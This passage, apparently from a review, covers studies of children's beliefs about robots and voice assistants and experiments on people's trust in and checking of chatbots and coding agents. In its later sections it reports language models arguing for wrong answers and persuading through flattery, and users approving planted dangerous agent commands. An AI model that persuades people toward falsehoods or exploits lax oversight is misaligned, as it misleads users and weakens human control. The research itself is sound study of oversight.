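### Leading questions and pretence

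What children hear just before an interview can influence their answers. Kahn and colleagues asked children whether the robot Robovie had feelings minutes after the children heard it say that a remark hurt its feelings. A child who said yes may have been repeating what the robot said. If younger children are more likely to believe what a machine tells them, the share of children who say yes would fall with age even if children of all ages had the same general ideas about robots.

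Young children also tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, which can also create a false decline with age. Suppose that 20 per cent of children at every age believe Alexa has feelings, but that 30 per cent of 4-year-olds and no 11-year-olds say yes to whatever an adult asks. Then 44 per cent of the 4-year-olds will say it does (30 per cent, plus a fifth of the other 70), compared with 20 per cent of the 11-year-olds.

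Flanagan and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a habit of saying yes, but it can't explain all their results, because children gave different answers about different machines. Older children were also much less likely to say that a machine could choose to go against its programming, on a question that offered two alternatives instead of a yes or no. However, the researchers found no effect of age when children chose between "person" and "computer", which also wasn't a yes-or-no question.

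Leaving out a "maybe" option can also distort answers. Half of the Scottish children chose "maybe" when Andries and Robertson asked whether a smart speaker could feel offended. Langer and colleagues allowed only yes or no, so unsure children had to pick one. If younger children tend to say yes when unsure and older children tend to say no, their guesses will look like a difference in belief.

Pretence can also be mistaken for belief, especially when the activity invites it. The youngest pupils in Ozturk and colleagues' study turned toys and story characters into chatbots. A teacher reported that one child could not trust a chatbot based on a class story because the character had eaten a whole picnic. The child was making a sensible judgement about a greedy character, so the remark doesn't show whether they thought software could eat. Group interviews may encourage similar play. In one of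 Andries and Robertson's groups, a boy imagined an insulted Alexa cutting off the power, and another added that it would become "the evil mastermind of your house". Other children were being cautious and thought it best to be polite in case there was "someone inside".

Researchers can ask children whether something is really true or only true in the game, or they can look for signs that do not depend on what the child says. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) compared children's ratings of a chatbot's abilities with their brain activity while they used it. Under some conditions, children who rated its ability to perceive more highly showed more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about minds, so their ratings were probably more than a habit of saying yes. But people also think about the minds of characters they know to be fictional,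 so brain activity cannot show that the children meant their answers literally.

### Growing up or being born later

Birth year could also explain some of the differences between age groups. The 11-year-olds in Flanagan and colleagues' study were born around 2009, before voice assistants were common at home, while the 4-year-olds, born around 2016, had grown up with them.

Flanagan and colleagues cite research in which older children also attributed fewer human-like qualities to animals and spirits. This is the best reason to think that growing up matters, because animals and spirits have not changed between one birth year and the next. A general change in how children think about minds would explain these declines as well as the one for machines, though birth year could also have an effect.

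Comparing old studies with new ones does not settle whether children born later are more sceptical, because the machines in the studies behaved differently. Two thirds of Kahn and colleagues' 9-year-olds said that Robovie, which begged not to go into a closet, had feelings. Little more than a fifth of Langer and colleagues' 6- to 10-year-olds said so of SmartBot, which only produced texts and pictures.

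A fair comparison would ask new children of the same ages the same questions about the same machine. Flanagan and colleagues have published their videos and questionnaire, so another team could show the same video of Alexa to 4- to 11-year-olds today. This would keep the machine constant, but it would not control for what the children had heard about AI since the original study.

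## Studies of children's exposure, repeated contact and teaching

Comparing 5-year-olds with 10-year-olds can show that older children think machines have less of a mind, but not whether using machines contributed to the difference. To find out, researchers have compared children with more and less contact with machines, questioned the same children repeatedly as they got used to a machine, and taught children what machines are. Most of these studies concern robots and voice assistants that predate language-model chatbots.

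### Children with more and less exposure

Young children tend to link intelligence with life. They have an informal theory of biology, which includes ideas about what living things can do, so a child who thinks a robot is not alive may conclude that it can't think either. Bernstein (2006), in *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, tested whether experience with robots weakens this link. Among children with little experience, judgements of intelligence were associated with judgements of being alive. The link was weaker among children with more experience, who also credited robots with more intelligence. Bernstein defined intelligence as the ability to acquire information and act on it independently. Some robots can do this without being alive, so the experienced children's answers were arguably more accurate.

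In 2008, Bernstein and Kevin Crowley published a study of 60 children aged 4 to 7. According to Festerling and colleagues, children with more robot experience relied less on intelligence and more on psychological qualities, such as feelings, to distinguish robots from living things. However, experience correlated with age, and boys had more of it than girls. Children's ideas about living things develop quickly between 4 and 7, so some of the apparent effect of robot experience may be due to growing up.

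Festerling and colleagues extended the method to voice assistants with 143 American children aged 7 to 11. The children's exposure to voice assistants did not correlate with age. The children looked at pictures of nine kinds of thing and ticked those that fitted each of 15 descriptions. Five descriptions concerned biology (such as needing food or water), five intelligence (such as learning to do new things) and five psychology (such as feeling happy or sad), so each thing could score from 0 to 5 on each dimension. The average scores are below.

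| | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Plants | 2.55 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 |
| Desktop computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| Drones | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Dolls | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The children evidently thought that a machine could be fairly intelligent while having little psychology. They did not attribute significantly more psychology to humanoid robots than to voice assistants, although only the robots looked human. Some of the ticks were probably playful or careless, since dolls' psychology scores were more than half those of voice assistants, and few children of this age can seriously believe that a doll feels pain.

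The scores for humans are even odder, because all five biology descriptions are true of humans but children ticked only 3.73 of them on average. The researchers had recruited parents through a website for paid online tasks and asked them to pass the second half of the survey to their child. They discarded 137 of the 280 responses for reasons such as implausibly fast answers, and they acknowledge that an adult could still have posed as a child.

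The researchers gave each child up to seven points for exposure, based on whether the child used a voice assistant, used it regularly, had one at home, had it on several devices, had one in their own room, knew family or friends with one, and had come across one in the media. Children with more exposure attributed slightly more psychology to machines in general. The correlation was 0.17, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.32, and exposure explained about 3 per cent of the differences between children. Exposure had no reliable link with how much biology or intelligence children attributed to machines, or with any of their scores for living things. If the six tests of exposure were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time.

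The researchers also found that the more exposed children separated living things from machines more on psychology. This sounds like a sharper boundary, but their measure doesn't show that. For each child they calculated

separation = | *z*(living things) − *z*(machines) |

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the child's score differs from the average child's. Imagine two children who both give living things the average psychology score of 2.28. One gives machines the average of 0.60, so both *z* values are zero and the separation is zero. The other gives machines 2.06, which is two standard deviations above average, so the separation is 2. The second child sees machines as almost equal to living things but gets the higher score. More exposed children may therefore have scored higher simply because they credited machines with more psychology.

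The difference in separation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for children's attitudes to technology. That adjustment is also hard to interpret, because children with more favourable attitudes ticked more biological descriptions of humans, cats and plants, and liking technology should not affect whether a child thinks cats need food. Careful children may have ticked more of the correct boxes and also answered the attitude questions differently. If so, the adjustment partly removed differences in how carefully children answered.

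Finally, the study compared children with quite similar experience of voice assistants. The "lower exposure" group included everyone with up to five points, which a child could earn by using a voice assistant at home several times a week. The results are little help in judging how these children would differ from children who had never used a voice assistant.

### Eight weeks with a robot

Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) followed the same children over time instead of comparing different children. They gave Dutch families a Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a bulldozer that plays games, makes speech-like sounds and shows joy or anger on a screen. Their analysis covers 342 children aged 8 and 9. In late summer 2019, the children watched a 26-second video of Cozmo and rated four statements from 1 to 5: that it does what it wants to do, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot and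 can think for itself. They rated the statements again after playing with Cozmo for half an hour, and then four more times at intervals of about two weeks.

The average rose from 2.88 to 3.42 after the first play session and was still 3.43 two weeks later. It then fell to 3.28, 3.24 and 3.22. This looks like a partial novelty effect, because only about a third of the initial rise had disappeared after eight weeks. The children still saw Cozmo as more human-like than before they met it.

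The average could also hide children who changed in different ways. The researchers looked for such differences with latent class growth analysis, a method that sorts people into a small number of groups with a shared path over time. Nobody assigns the groups in advance. The software searches for the set of paths that makes the observed ratings most probable, and estimates how likely each child is to belong to each group. In this study, each path had the form

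rating = *a* + *b* × *λ* + error

where *a* is the group's rating before meeting Cozmo, *b* is the rise after the first play session, and *λ* is the share of that rise present at a given time. By definition, *λ* is 0 before the first session and 1 just after it. If *λ* later falls to 0.2, four fifths of the rise has gone.

Kühne and colleagues settled on two groups. Their estimates imply these paths.

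| | Children | Before meeting Cozmo | After first play | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 266 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 3.66 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Smaller group | 76 | 2.14 | 2.71 | 2.61 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.10 |

Playing with Cozmo raised both groups' anthropomorphism ratings by about the same amount. The smaller group, made up of children who had been sceptical from the start, then returned to its original ratings, while the larger group kept most of the increase. The smaller group contained only 22 per cent of the children but accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the average rating.

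The choice of two groups was partly a judgement. A four-group model fitted the data better, but one of its groups had only 16 children. The method also assumes that everyone in a group follows the same path and treats any other variation as error. It would divide children into groups even if they differed only by degree, so the two paths are better read as a summary than as proof that there are two kinds of child.

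The children's answers also became more consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers to a set of questions agree (1 is the maximum), was 0.57 after the first play session and at least 0.72 from the fourth week. The researchers suggest that the children had not yet decided what Cozmo was at first. If so, most of them eventually settled on seeing it as more human-like than they had at the start.

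It is less clear why the ratings fell. Lemaignan and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that anthropomorphism peaks at the first meeting, declines as people learn to predict a robot, and then levels off. The Cozmo ratings fit that pattern, but children may also have got bored and stopped playing. Nobody prompted them to use the robot after the first session, and the analysis did not account for how much each child played. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same questions without having a Cozmo.

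Children who had seen more real robots on television, online or in print were more likely to be in the larger group. Each extra point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by 1.72, which would raise a typical child's chance from 78 to about 86 per cent. The researchers also asked parents about problems with other children, as a rough sign that a child might want company, but the answers did not predict the child's group, and neither did curiosity, sex or age (8 or 9).

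Two shorter studies, both summarised by Kühne and colleagues, show why a single score may miss part of the change. Michaelis and Mutlu gave twelve children aged 10 to 12 a reading robot for two weeks. The number who attributed emotions and personality to it rose from two to nine, and the number who felt it was a companion rose from seven to ten. But the number who described it in human terms fell from eleven to six, and the number who described it as aware or alive fell from twelve to eight. With so few children, the figures are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a child can come to see a robot as more of a character while also seeing it as less of a living thing.

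In the other study, van den Berghe and colleagues gave 104 five-year-olds seven language lessons with a humanoid robot over three weeks. The children's average anthropomorphism score did not change significantly. Scores fell for 35 children, rose for 25 and stayed the same for the rest. The researchers measured the children only twice, so many of these changes could be chance variation in how a five-year-old answers. The Cozmo panel had six measurements, which made it easier to tell a lasting change from a stray answer.

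### A year with a smart speaker

For *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) obtained the Google Home records of 18 American families, covering an average of 58 weeks between 2017 and 2019. They also interviewed the parents and 25 children separately.

Children aged 5 to 7 still saw the speaker as a person after months of use. They said it had feelings, thoughts and intentions, and that its voice belonged to someone who could appear in real life. One 5-year-old boy said, "I miss him when I am not at home", and thought the speaker missed him too. Children over 7 treated it as a machine. They tested its intelligence, and when it failed they told it things like "you are just a dumb device".

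The researchers conclude that young children's personification persists over time. But they interviewed the children about their beliefs only once, and inferred the earlier beliefs from what the children had said to the speaker. Five children started using it before they turned 7 and were older by the interview. Any change in those children could have come from a year of use or from being a year older.

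What children say to a speaker also doesn't reliably show what they believe. After about a year, a 6-year-old girl largely stopped telling the speaker about her emotions and asking it personal questions, and began using it for music and to control other devices. In the interview she still treated it as a person, though the records alone might suggest she had realised it was a machine. Another girl, who was 4 when she started, asked the speaker at least every other week for six months whether it loved her. It picked its replies from a prepared list, and she counted it as a best friend until it gave a different answer. According to her mother, she grew out of asking without realising how the speaker chose its replies.

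Children did learn to operate the speaker. They shortened their sentences, spoke louder and changed their rhythm, and most needed their parents' help with this only for the first two or three months. In *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) looked for similar learning in nine German families who had never owned a voice assistant. The families, which included 11 children aged 6 to 11, used an Amazon Echo Dot for five weeks in early 2020.

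Both children and adults became less likely to repeat a request that had failed. Children did so 5.5 times per 100 failed or repaired requests in the first part of the study and 2.8 times in the second, while adults went from 3.5 to 1.8. They may have learned that the same words would probably fail again. However, the drop was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant change in how often people reworded a request, changed their pronunciation or gave up without trying again. The researchers also found no effect of age, but nine families are too few to rule one out.

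One exchange shows why failures taught the children so little. In the third week, a boy and a girl asked Alexa which animal is the most agile. It told them about the most venomous animal, then the smartest, the longest and the smallest, and then said that it liked seahorses. According to records the children could not see, the software had sometimes misheard the German word for "most agile" as similar words, such as those for "most venomous" and "longest". The children changed the wording a little, tried speaking louder and gave up. They could not easily tell whether Alexa had misheard them, didn't know the answer or was being silly.

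Children learned even less from use about what happens to their recordings. Twelve of the children in Garg and Sengupta's study did not know that Google stored their voice commands until the researchers showed them. One 15-year-old called the discovery "creepy". Storing a command does not change the reply, so children could use the speaker every day for years without any reason to suspect that their commands were stored. Mavrina and colleagues cite research by Szczuka and colleagues suggesting that children may know too little about voice assistants to understand the consequences for their data.

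### Telling children what machines are

The twelve children had not learned about the stored recordings in months of use, but did as soon as someone told them. This suggests that instruction has a clear advantage over use for facts that a product hides from its users, although this was not an experiment on teaching and nobody checked later whether the children remembered.

Beliefs about a machine's mind may be harder to change in this way. In an experiment described by Festerling and colleagues, van Straten and colleagues told children that a robot lacks human psychological capacities, but the children still placed it somewhere between a human and a computer. Under the traditional view, they had not fully accepted the lesson, but they may have accepted it and still thought the robot was unlike either a person or an ordinary machine, as the new ontological category hypothesis suggests.

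A lesson can also have an effect even if children still give an in-between answer afterwards. Suppose that children rate a robot from 0 (just like a computer) to 10 (just like a human). A lesson that moved their rating from 8 to 3 would have changed their minds considerably, even though 3 is still in between. The size of the shift is therefore a better measure of the lesson's effect than whether children give the adult's answer afterwards.

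Children may learn something different from making machines than from hearing about them. Festerling and colleagues cite research by Gaudiello and colleagues that linked experience of building and programming robots to more nuanced ideas about what robots are. In Festerling and colleagues' own survey, however, children who rated themselves as more competent with technology did not classify machines differently. Those ratings may have reflected skill in using devices more than knowledge of how they work.

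This distinction could explain why experience with robots seemed to lead children to separate intelligence from life, while exposure to voice assistants went with attributing slightly more psychology to machines. Festerling and colleagues point out that in research on exposure to robots, children often learn how the robots work, which emphasises the difference between people and machines. Children mostly just talk to voice assistants, which gives them more reason to think of the device in social terms. But the children in the two studies also differed in age, and they grew up more than a decade apart with very different technology.

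Most children first learn about these devices from their parents, who mainly teach them how to get results. In one family that Garg and Sengupta studied, a 10-year-old asked for a song by Justin Bieber and got the wrong music, so his father repeated the request with exaggerated vowels and the boy copied him. This was useful, but it didn't explain why the speaker had failed to recognize the request.

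Parents in five families reinforced the mistaken belief by using a command that made the speaker repeat whatever they said, so that it appeared to tell the children to eat their vegetables or tidy their rooms. One father said his child gladly cleaned up because the child thought his best friend was asking. Several parents felt uneasy about doing this. A child in such a home has good reason to think the speaker has wishes of its own, since it makes requests that nobody seems to have told it to make.

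The case for instruction is stronger for how machines work than for whether they have minds, but it is provisional because children who build robots may have been more interested in machines to begin with. A fair test would randomly assign children to use a machine, have a lesson about it, do both or do neither, and then question them several times. The Cozmo researchers came close to doing part of this. At the end of their study, they told the children how robots work and how they differ from humans, but they gave the last questionnaire before this explanation. Another questionnaire a few weeks later could have shown whether the larger group's ratings finally fell.

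### From speakers and robots to chatbots

According to an undated text published by FWO, a Belgian research funder, there is no long-term evidence yet on how daily interaction with AI companions shapes children, and long-term studies are needed. For now, the older studies offer some guidance, but chatbots differ from the earlier machines in ways that could change the results.

The older children in Garg and Sengupta's study exposed the speaker as a machine by finding its limits, which was easy to do. One boy asked about George Washington and then wanted to hear the name of Washington's birthplace again, but he had to repeat the president's full name because the speaker did not keep track of the conversation. A language-model chatbot can usually answer such a question. It can also reply to "Do you love me?" in new words each time, so a child is less likely to notice a repeated answer. If anthropomorphism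 of robots and speakers fades because children reach the limits of what the machine can do, it may fade more slowly with chatbots.

Chatbots, like smart speakers, store data invisibly, so children will probably still need someone to tell them about it. Lessons about how the machine produces its replies will need more revision. In 2018 a parent could correctly explain that a smart speaker picks its declarations of love from a list, but a child who applies that explanation to ChatGPT will mistakenly believe, as many adults do, that it retrieves stored answers.

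## Experiments on whether practice improves trust and checking

People who misunderstand how a chatbot works may still know when to check its answers. Researchers can test this skill more directly than most folk theories, because they can measure whether users accept correct factual answers and reject wrong ones.

### Measuring reliance

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability, for example when a user decides which of a chatbot's answers to accept.

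| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Rejected | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent. This user gains very little by judging the answers, since 84 per cent of those they accept are right, compared with 80 per cent if they had accepted them all.

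If the user assumes that every answer they accepted is right and every answer they rejected is wrong, they will think the chatbot is 91 per cent accurate, which is 11 points too high. But a user can estimate the chatbot's accuracy well without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Under the same assumption, someone who accepted 80 of the 100 answers at random would estimate its accuracy correctly, but would still accept about 16 of the 20 wrong answers.

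Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve). If someone picks one right and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the user is more confident in the right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When a user only accepts or rejects, the AUC is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

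AUC = (0.95 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.60

Practice could improve either trust or checking without improving the other. For example, a user might learn that a chatbot is right four times out of five but still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

### Earlier research on automation

Psychologists studied these problems for decades in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and other automated aids. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how to match people's trust to what a machine can do. It stressed that trust guides how much people rely on a machine but does not completely determine it. A person in a hurry may accept an answer they don't much trust, so a survey about trust can't replace a test of which answers people accept.

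Early errors can push people from too much trust to too little. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

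That result suggests that explaining chatbots to people may not make them use chatbots more carefully. A user who learns why language models invent references may feel that the problem is under control and check fewer references.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who fail to monitor automation properly. This complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that an automated aid doesn't flag and to follow its incorrect advice. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias either.

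According to the review, attention partly explains both. Practice may make someone better at a task, but they still have other tasks to do, and they have little reason to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right. This should apply more to someone who writes emails while a chatbot works in another window than to someone reading a single ChatGPT answer, who can take as long as they like.

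### How well people judge a chatbot's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, answered by the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

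People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. To measure this, the researchers grouped the judgements by level of confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of judgements in the group × | average confidence − accuracy |)

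For GPT-3.5 this error was about 29 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen questions that covered the whole range from easy to hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of them right and PaLM 2 only 50 per cent. Someone who had correctly learned from everyday use that chatbots usually get such questions right would have looked overconfident in this experiment.

The choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination as easily. Participants' average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, almost the same as the invented user's, who accepted 15 of the 20 wrong answers. The models' probabilities, which participants could not see, separated right from wrong answers much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the wording of their replies did not convey it.

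Participants were also more confident in longer explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and if anything the AUC was slightly lower with long explanations (0.54 against 0.57). Treating detail as a sign of knowledge works fairly well with people but badly with chatbots, which can produce detail about anything.

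People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's probabilities, both calibration and discrimination improved. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They knew that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who changed the model's answer were right 33 per cent of the time, but would have been right 39 per cent of the time if they had kept it.

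The choice of questions can make the results far more dramatic. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* describes an experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro that used questions AI models usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. With AI, people's accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent and their confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. The experiment shows how badly a chatbot's errors can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

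### Practice without feedback

Judging a chatbot's answer is different from judging one's own work with a chatbot. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* points out that a system can improve the finished product more than it improves the user's understanding. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge such joint work. In its first experiment, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once for each problem.

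The researchers asked for estimates before and after, which shows what 20 rounds of practice did to people's beliefs.

| Problems solved out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| By ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

Both estimates were too high at the start and slightly higher at the end. The figures for ChatGPT alone need some care. The answers are more spread out than a scale from 0 to 20 allows, so a few people must have entered numbers outside that range. But the estimates also rose by more than a point among the 81 participants who scored 14 or 16, whose answers do not have this problem.

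Without being told which answers were right, participants had little to learn from except ChatGPT's fluent explanations. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely asked ChatGPT more than one question per problem. (The first experiment nevertheless recorded 11,944 prompts, or 2.4 per problem, so some participants must have asked many more.)

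The second experiment added a group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate | Actual errors per error expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Without (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

People without AI overestimated their score by just as many points, so the experiment does not show that ChatGPT made people more overconfident in that sense. But ChatGPT users underestimated their errors by a larger factor (last column). They made 6.7 errors on average and expected 2.9, a ratio of 2.3, compared with 1.6 for people without AI. As in the calculation of unnoticed errors, this ratio matters more than the difference in points to someone deciding whether to check an answer.

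### AI literacy

In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people worked with AI, and those who reported more technical understanding of it overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

This claim is stronger than the evidence. The correlation was 0.21, with a plausible range of about 0.09 to 0.33, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant link with overestimation. The main weakness is that participants rated their own literacy. People who rate themselves highly at everything would report both a good understanding of AI and a good score on the test, even if literacy had no effect on confidence.

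*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) provides a reason to distrust such ratings. It reports that an AI literacy workshop improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Yet the students' self-ratings on a questionnaire barely changed, and predicted neither how they regulated their use nor how well they did.

The workshop result also seems to conflict with the older finding that training does not prevent automation bias. This may be because practising how to question a machine's answers teaches people what to do when a reply appears, which they don't learn from just being told that it makes mistakes. The students also had only one task to attend to, whereas automation complacency appears when people have several competing tasks.

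### Practice with feedback

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) names a lack of feedback as one reason people evaluate themselves superficially when they use AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback helps. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

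In the first four conversations, the researchers always had a "helpful" model argue for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one argue for the wrong answer. They used the fifth conversation to measure how far participants would still follow the model. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did.

| How often people followed the model | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
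|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned which kind of model they had only when they got feedback. Without it, a model that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference in the bottom row is not reliable). The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right, so participants could seldom tell from their own knowledge that the model was wrong. Knowing the subject can partly replace feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned to discount a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

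People relied heavily on the models from the first conversations, rather than coming to trust the helpful model gradually, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. The study with camouflaged soldiers found a similar pattern two decades earlier. In another of the experiments, which compared language models with human advisers and gave feedback, people followed the models 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent. A good record also raised trust in the models more than in the humans.

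The first experiment, which gave feedback, does not show that feedback will calibrate people's trust in real chatbots, because it compared a model that was always right with one that was always wrong. It also included a model that had been right half the time, but how often people followed it did not differ significantly from how often they followed either of the others. Real chatbots differ much less in accuracy, so a few answers are weak evidence of which is better. A model with 95 per cent accuracy has an 81 per cent chance of getting four answers in a row right (0.95⁴), and a model with 80 per cent accuracy has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). Four right answers therefore only double the odds that the user has the better model. Twenty in a row would multiply the odds by about 31, but few people check 20 answers in a row.

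Feedback improved participants' sense of how often a model was right, but there is little sign that it helped them spot which particular answers were wrong. The models were not reliably more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a wrong answer, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion.

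All this happened over five short conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial tested over-reliance only once, at the end. A more informative experiment would give regular users feedback for several weeks, then remove the feedback and plant errors.

### Supervising a coding agent

Programmers get some of this feedback at work, because bad code often fails when it runs. Many now use agents, AI systems that use tools to do things such as edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could have it approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt it while it was working.

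| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn here is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may still be watching closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate rose from 5% to 9%, which fits both descriptions.

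Part of the rise in interruptions may be automatic. Someone who approves each action can simply refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose that experience changed nothing except the share of sessions with automatic approval, from 20 to 40 per cent, and that sessions of both kinds had equally many turns. If people interrupted *m* per cent of turns when approving by hand and *a* per cent when approving automatically, then

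0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9

which gives *m* = 1 and *a* = 21. Experience would then have no effect on how closely people watch within either kind of session. Whether people interrupt that often under automatic approval is a question Anthropic could answer from its records, by reporting the two kinds of session separately.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic's analysis, published on 18 February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. They may have wanted more automation from their first week, much as the most active Copilot users differed from the others in their earliest conversations.

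An interruption is also not always a sign of good supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had what they needed. The interruption rate also leaves out the errors that users missed. If newer users catch 5 of 10 errors in every 100 turns, and experienced users attempt harder work and catch 9 of 25, the experienced users interrupt more often but miss a larger share of the errors.

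### Complacency or a better use of attention

The evidence of complacency is stronger for individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them, though that rate would be appropriate if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, which is an over-reliance rate of 86 per cent in the terms used for chatbot answers.

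Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Practice was associated with worse checking, at least within a session, as the research on automation would predict. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful to begin with, so fatigue or habit may not explain the whole drop. They were also working on a test system, where destroying a file would not have harmed them. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

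The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval but 3 per cent of its permission requests, so they evidently still read some of what they are asked to approve. They may have rejected plans only because they preferred another approach, but the difference fits the idea that people save their attention for decisions that matter to them.

Checking less can also be sensible. If a check takes a minute and catches any error, and an unnoticed error takes 20 minutes to repair, checking is worthwhile only when more than 1 output in 20 is wrong. The right amount of checking therefore falls as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This drop could reflect either well-calibrated trust or complacency.

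Each reading is probably right about a different part of the work. People who use agents a lot seem to keep control of the agent's goal but pay little attention to the small requests it makes along the way. This is reasonable unless a request would do serious damage, such as deleting a database. To find out whether months of experience make people better or worse at catching such a request, researchers would need to plant one in the ordinary work of new and long-standing users. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes that comparison.

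### From one model or task to another

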